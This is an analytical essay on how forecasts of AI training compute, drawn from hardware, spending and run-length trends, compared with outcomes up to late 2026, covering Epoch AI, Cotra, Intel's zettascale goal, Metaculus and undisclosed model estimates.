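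Anthropic's spending on computing has quadrupled each year, twice as fast as the requirements in Barnett's catalogue, so the company can afford more and more large experiments. This growth also makes the two explanations hard to separate, because algorithms and research hardware have improved together. Hardware probably still affects the pace of progress by determining how many ideas researchers can test, even though the size of the largest possible training run has become a poor guide to the next model's capabilities.

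## Forecasts made from hardware trends, and how they turned out

Forecasters have often extended hardware trends to predict how much computation future models will use. Their predictions depend mostly on which trend they choose. Starting from a 2021 model, different trends predict that the largest training run of late 2026 will use anywhere from less than a hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4 to more than 200 times as much.

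### From hardware to training compute

A forecast of training compute usually multiplies three growth rates:

**growth in training compute = growth in hardware spending × growth in speed per dollar × growth in run length**

In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the leading clusters cost 1.9 times as much each year and were 2.5 times as fast, so speed per dollar grew 1.32-fold. Epoch AI found that the largest models' training runs became 1.53 times as long each year after 2018. Together these rates give

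1.9 × 1.32 × 1.53 = 3.8

Epoch AI's own calculation uses chips instead of dollars. The speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year and the number of chips grew 1.69-fold. Multiplying these by the growth in run length gives 3.6-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold when Epoch AI measured training compute directly. The product is lower because developers did not disclose all three quantities for every model. For the models with complete data, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

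Longer training runs provided about a third of the total growth, but Epoch AI expects training times to reach their practical limit around 2027. If nothing replaced their contribution, growth would fall from 4.2-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

Some studies measure the cost of a training run instead of the cost of a cluster, and a forecaster who uses them must not multiply by run length separately. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) charged each run for the share of the chips' useful life that it took up, so its cost figures already include run length. It found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold growth in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to Epoch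 AI's direct estimate of 5 for training compute.

The next table projects the training compute of Gopher, DeepMind's language model of December 2021, five years ahead at different growth rates. A detailed count puts Gopher's training compute at about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter more than the simple formula gives.

| Trend | Factor per year | Factor over five years | Gopher extended to December 2026 (FLOP) |
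|---|---|---|---|
| Combined TOP500 score, 2021–2026 | 1.45 | 6.4 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Speed of leading AI clusters, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 98 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Training compute of the largest models, after 2018 | 4.2 | 1,300 | 8.2 × 10^26 |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 3,125 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI's trend, 2012–2018 | 11.5 | 200,000 | 1.3 × 10^29 |

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, lies between the second and third rows. The TOP500 trend is a poor basis for the forecast because it measures 64-bit speed and leaves out most company clusters. The cluster trend measures the right kind of hardware, but it does not account for developers training for longer and using a larger share of their chips for one model.

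### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the training compute of the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Across the 15 systems it plotted, training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from the image-recognition network AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of chip improvement, would have given a sevenfold increase.

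The trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to the plot and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, instead of the roughly ten the trend implied. Similarly, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computation as the 2012 model. That is at most about twice AlphaGo Zero's increase.

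AlphaGo Zero explains much of the disagreement. DeepMind trained it by having it play against itself, and most of the computation went into simulating games. A trend line that ends at such an unusual system is too steep, and one that starts there is too flat. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues repeated the analysis with many more models and found that training computation doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, or grew 4.3-fold a year.

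In 2024 Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI updated that study with three times as many estimates. They included models that were highly cited, set a record on a recognised test, had historical importance or were widely used. Their growth rates differ by group and period:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
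| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 3.3 | 2.8–4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |

Language models grew fast before 2020 because they started small. Once GPT-3 had caught up with the largest models of other kinds, language models grew at nearly the same rate as the rest. Sevilla and Roldán suggest a similar reason for the general slowdown around 2018. Early experiments could grow quickly because they used only a small part of the hardware that developers could already buy. Runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Sevilla and Roldán were not confident in this explanation, and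 the date of the slowdown depends on the method used.

They recommend assuming that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, and they tested this rate on models that already existed. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, fourfold annual growth would lead to 4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, and fivefold growth to 8 × 10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

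This test is easier than a real forecast because the growth rates were estimated partly from the models being predicted. Using only data from before GPT-3, Sevilla and Roldán found growth of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest. Those rates put the December 2023 record between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A careful forecaster in 2020 could therefore have given a range that included the right order of magnitude, but it would have been fifteenfold wide.

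Epoch AI currently puts the growth in training compute for leading language models since 2020 at a factor of 5 a year. This is compatible with the factor of 4.2, which covers all kinds of large models over a longer period. But over five years, the higher rate gives 2.4 times as much training compute as the lower one.

### When costs would end the trend

OpenAI's trend implied costs that nobody could pay for long. Training compute grew 11.5-fold a year on this trend, so costs would grow about eightfold a year even if speed per dollar improved by 40% a year. Within two months of the trend's publication, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long experiments could keep growing at that rate.

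Lohn and Musser extended the trend and compared its cost with that of large public projects and with national income. They calculated that by 2026 a single training run would cost as much as the annual output of the United States. In its summary, CSET gives three reasons for an approaching slowdown: the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. CSET adds that the slowdown "may have already begun".

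The forecasts were right about OpenAI's trend. At a rental price of $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, one dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, so Grok 4's training compute would cost around $700 million. Even if the trend had restarted from Gopher, which was far below OpenAI's original line, a training run in late 2026 would cost about $180 billion.

The broader expectation that developers would soon struggle to use ever more computation was less accurate. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later repeated it, reporting that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. But training compute grew about 800-fold in the three years and seven months between Gopher and Grok 4. Lohn and Musser had identified real constraints, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies had far more money to spend than 2021 budgets suggested.

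#### Cotra's assumptions about 2025

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. It used the computation of the human brain and of evolution as guides to how much training such a system might need. The affordability part rested on these assumptions about hardware:

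- In 2025, one dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP.
- The price of computation would then halve every two and a half years, up to a limit of 10^24 FLOP per dollar.
- The most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars.

Multiplying the first and third assumptions gives a largest run of

4 × 10^17 × 10^9 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so the forecast of training compute was only 20% too low, partly by luck. The rental figures above suggest that computation cost little more than half what Cotra expected, but that Grok 4 also cost less than the forecast $1 billion, so the two errors largely cancelled out. Prices have since fallen faster than the forecast assumed, with chip performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years, partly because chips now use lower-precision arithmetic.

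A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments, answered similar questions in 2022. Their median forecast for hardware, 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar by the end of 2024, was very accurate. But they expected the most expensive run by then to cost only $35 million, and even the most aggressive estimate in the comparison with Cotra was $70 million. Together, the two medians imply a largest run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Gemini Ultra had already used twice that by the end of 2023, and Grok 4 used 20 times the forecast amount in 2025.

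The comparison with Cotra suggests that spending was harder to predict than hardware. The two hardware forecasts for roughly the same date differed by less than a factor of two, while the spending forecasts differed by a factor of almost 30. Speed per dollar depends on chip designs and factories that companies plan years ahead, but spending can rise tenfold within a few years if investors change their minds about what a larger model is worth.

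### Intel's zettascale target

In October 2021 Intel announced "zetta 2027", a goal of reaching one zettaflop/s (10^21 operations per second, or 1,000 exaflop/s). Intel noted that the previous thousandfold increase, from petascale to exascale, had taken more than 12 years, and planned to make the next one in five. ServeTheHome's *Raja’s Chip Notes Lay Out Intel’s Path to Zettascale* reports that Raja Koduri, who led Intel's accelerated computing and graphics group, gave a slightly looser schedule of an exaflop/s in 2022 and a zettaflop/s in 2027 or 2028.

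A thousandfold increase in five years means fourfold growth a year. The step from petascale to exascale had taken 12 years, an average of 1.8-fold growth a year. Intel was therefore assuming that the annual growth factor would more than double, at a time when growth in the TOP500 was slowing.

The target of one zettaflop/s is far from being met at 64-bit precision. LineShine, the fastest machine listed in November 2026, reached 2.2 exaflop/s, about one five-hundredth of the target. Aurora, which uses Intel's own processors and accelerators, reached 1.0 exaflop/s. If the top score kept growing at the average rate since 2021, it would pass one zettaflop/s in about 2045.

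Electricity alone would rule out a 64-bit machine of this size by 2027. The most efficient supercomputer on the June 2026 list performed 73.3 billion operations per second for each watt. At that efficiency, a zettaflop/s would require

10^21 / (73.3 × 10^9) = 1.36 × 10^10 watts, or 13.6 gigawatts

That is 11 times as much as the computing equipment of Colossus 2 uses.

The outcome is different at 16 bits. In *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri*, Cutress asked what Intel meant by zettascale as distinct from a zettaflop/s. The distinction mattered because Colossus 2 had a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.46 zettaflop/s in November 2026, a year ahead of Intel's date. It used around $40 billion of chips, at the prices in the previous section, and none of Intel's accelerators. Koduri's plan depended on large improvements in the machine, whereas the AI companies mostly bought more hardware and used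 numbers with fewer bits. IBM's qubit roadmap from the same period failed in the opposite way, since IBM met its numerical targets but the processors were less useful than it had predicted.

### What forecasters on Metaculus expected

In early 2021, Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit probabilities for future events, asked several questions about computing hardware. *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)* was about the combined TOP500 score, *What will the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021) was about the leading machine, and *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* was about the largest training run. The table gives the median forecast and the 25th to 75th percentile range. Rows with an asterisk use a version of the forecast that gave more weight to forecasters with good records.

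| Question | Median forecast | 25th to 75th percentile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined TOP500 score, June 2021* | 3.17 exaflop/s | 2.87–3.99 | 2.80 |
| Combined TOP500 score, November 2021 | 4.07 exaflop/s | 3.44–4.68 | 3.04 |
| Combined TOP500 score, November 2022* | 5.42 exaflop/s | 4.72–6.17 | 4.86 |
| Leading TOP500 machine, November 2022 | 1.34 exaflop/s | 1.06–1.58 | 1.10 |
| Largest training run by January 2022 | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.7–3.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
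| Largest training run by February 2023* | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.3–10 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

Every outcome was below the median forecast. The largest relative error on the TOP500 was for November 2021, when the forecast was a third too high. Frontier's absence from that list could account for the whole error, since adding its 1.10 exaflop/s would have brought the total to 4.14 exaflop/s, almost exactly the forecast. Forecasters who expected an exascale machine on the list were wrong more about the date than about the technology.

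The training-run questions show how much a forecast's score can depend on its deadline. By February 2023, the largest published run was a little over half the size forecasters expected. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the forecast.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions, ten of them about computing hardware. Two were about the American share of TOP500 performance, and both outcomes were slightly above the median. The other eight were about speed, price or training compute, and all the outcomes were lower than expected. This is weaker evidence of a general bias than it looks, because several questions depended on the same machines and the same two years.

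Forecasters did worst on the price of graphics cards. They predicted that the best card available in January 2022 would score 69 points per dollar on a graphics benchmark, and the actual figure was 23. They had assumed that the long-term rise in performance per dollar would continue, but pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed prices up sharply.

Metaculus' question on the top-performing supercomputer of June 2030 (2021) is still unresolved. It closed in March 2025 with a median forecast of 49.9 exaflop/s and a middle range of 20 to 114. To reach the median, the leading score would have to grow 2.4-fold a year from LineShine's result in November 2026. It would reach only about 7 exaflop/s at the 1.38-fold rate of the past five years, and only 22 at the 1.91-fold rate of the early 2010s. The median will almost certainly be too high unless the owner of a large AI cluster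 runs the benchmark.

### Gopher's trend line in late 2026

If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from Gopher, it would reach 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2026. The confidence interval Sevilla and Roldán found for this rate, 3.6 to 4.9, gives a range of 3.8 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP after five years. Grok 4's training compute is inside that range, at about 60% of the central figure, so the trend has held up well on this measure.

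Growth was much less regular than the end point suggests. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the trend line was at 1.1 × 10^26, and Grok 4's training run was more than four times as large. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run a year later. If it remains the record in December 2026, growth since Gopher will have averaged 3.8-fold a year.

Hardware can't explain the pause. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs each month. Twenty GPT-4 runs take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so that site could have matched most of Grok 4's training compute in a month. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double the number of runs per month by the end of 2026, and the largest site's capacity in fact tripled.

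A better explanation, from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that companies were spending heavily on experiments to find more efficient training methods before committing to very large runs. Competitors also had little reason to train larger models after Grok 4, since testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Multiplying spending by speed per dollar gives a reliable forecast only if developers keep putting a similar share of their budget into the largest run. That share seems to have fallen at some companies.

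#### Estimates without disclosure

A larger run may already have taken place. Most developers no longer publish parameter and token counts, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from other clues. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. It recorded 3.4 × 10^25, near the geometric mean of that range. Epoch had even less information about Claude Opus 4, so it compared the model with smaller and competing ones and recorded an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which it labelled "speculative".

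According to Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's figures, an estimate labelled "confident" could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. Taken literally, these margins put Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The low end is less than twice the largest training run published by early 2023, and the high end is ten times Grok 4.

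Errors in single estimates matter less for long-term growth rates. If the last model in a five-year series used three times the estimated training compute, the true annual growth factor is 3^(1/5) times the estimate, or about 25% higher. The compute estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 31 for the true growth factor to be almost double the estimate. Studies that fit a line through many models are even less sensitive to single errors, as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

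Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that some estimates of training compute were too high. After Kaplan wrote that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, Vladimir Nesov revised his figures in a reply to backslashN on LessWrong. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 series but now thought that several of its models were below 10^26, which would make his guess at least three times too high for those models. He had based the guess partly on prices and likely profit margins, which reflect the cost of running a model more directly than the cost of training it.

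Projections that count models have the same weakness. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by early 2027, based on trends in spending, the number of models released each year, and how many of them come close to the largest run. That number looks high if a leading developer released most of its 2026 models below the threshold, but it is hard to check because other companies are secretive.

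A more direct test of the trend will come in 2027. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. The trend line from Gopher reaches that level in late January. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but the company has delayed that training run. A developer could also pass the threshold without announcing it.

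Lawmakers have to set thresholds despite these gaps. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that a limit of 10^26 FLOP alone would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had treated that figure as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP, for large developers, even though frontier training compute was thought to be growing fivefold a year. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the company's figures put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is the usual reason developers give for keeping such figures secret.
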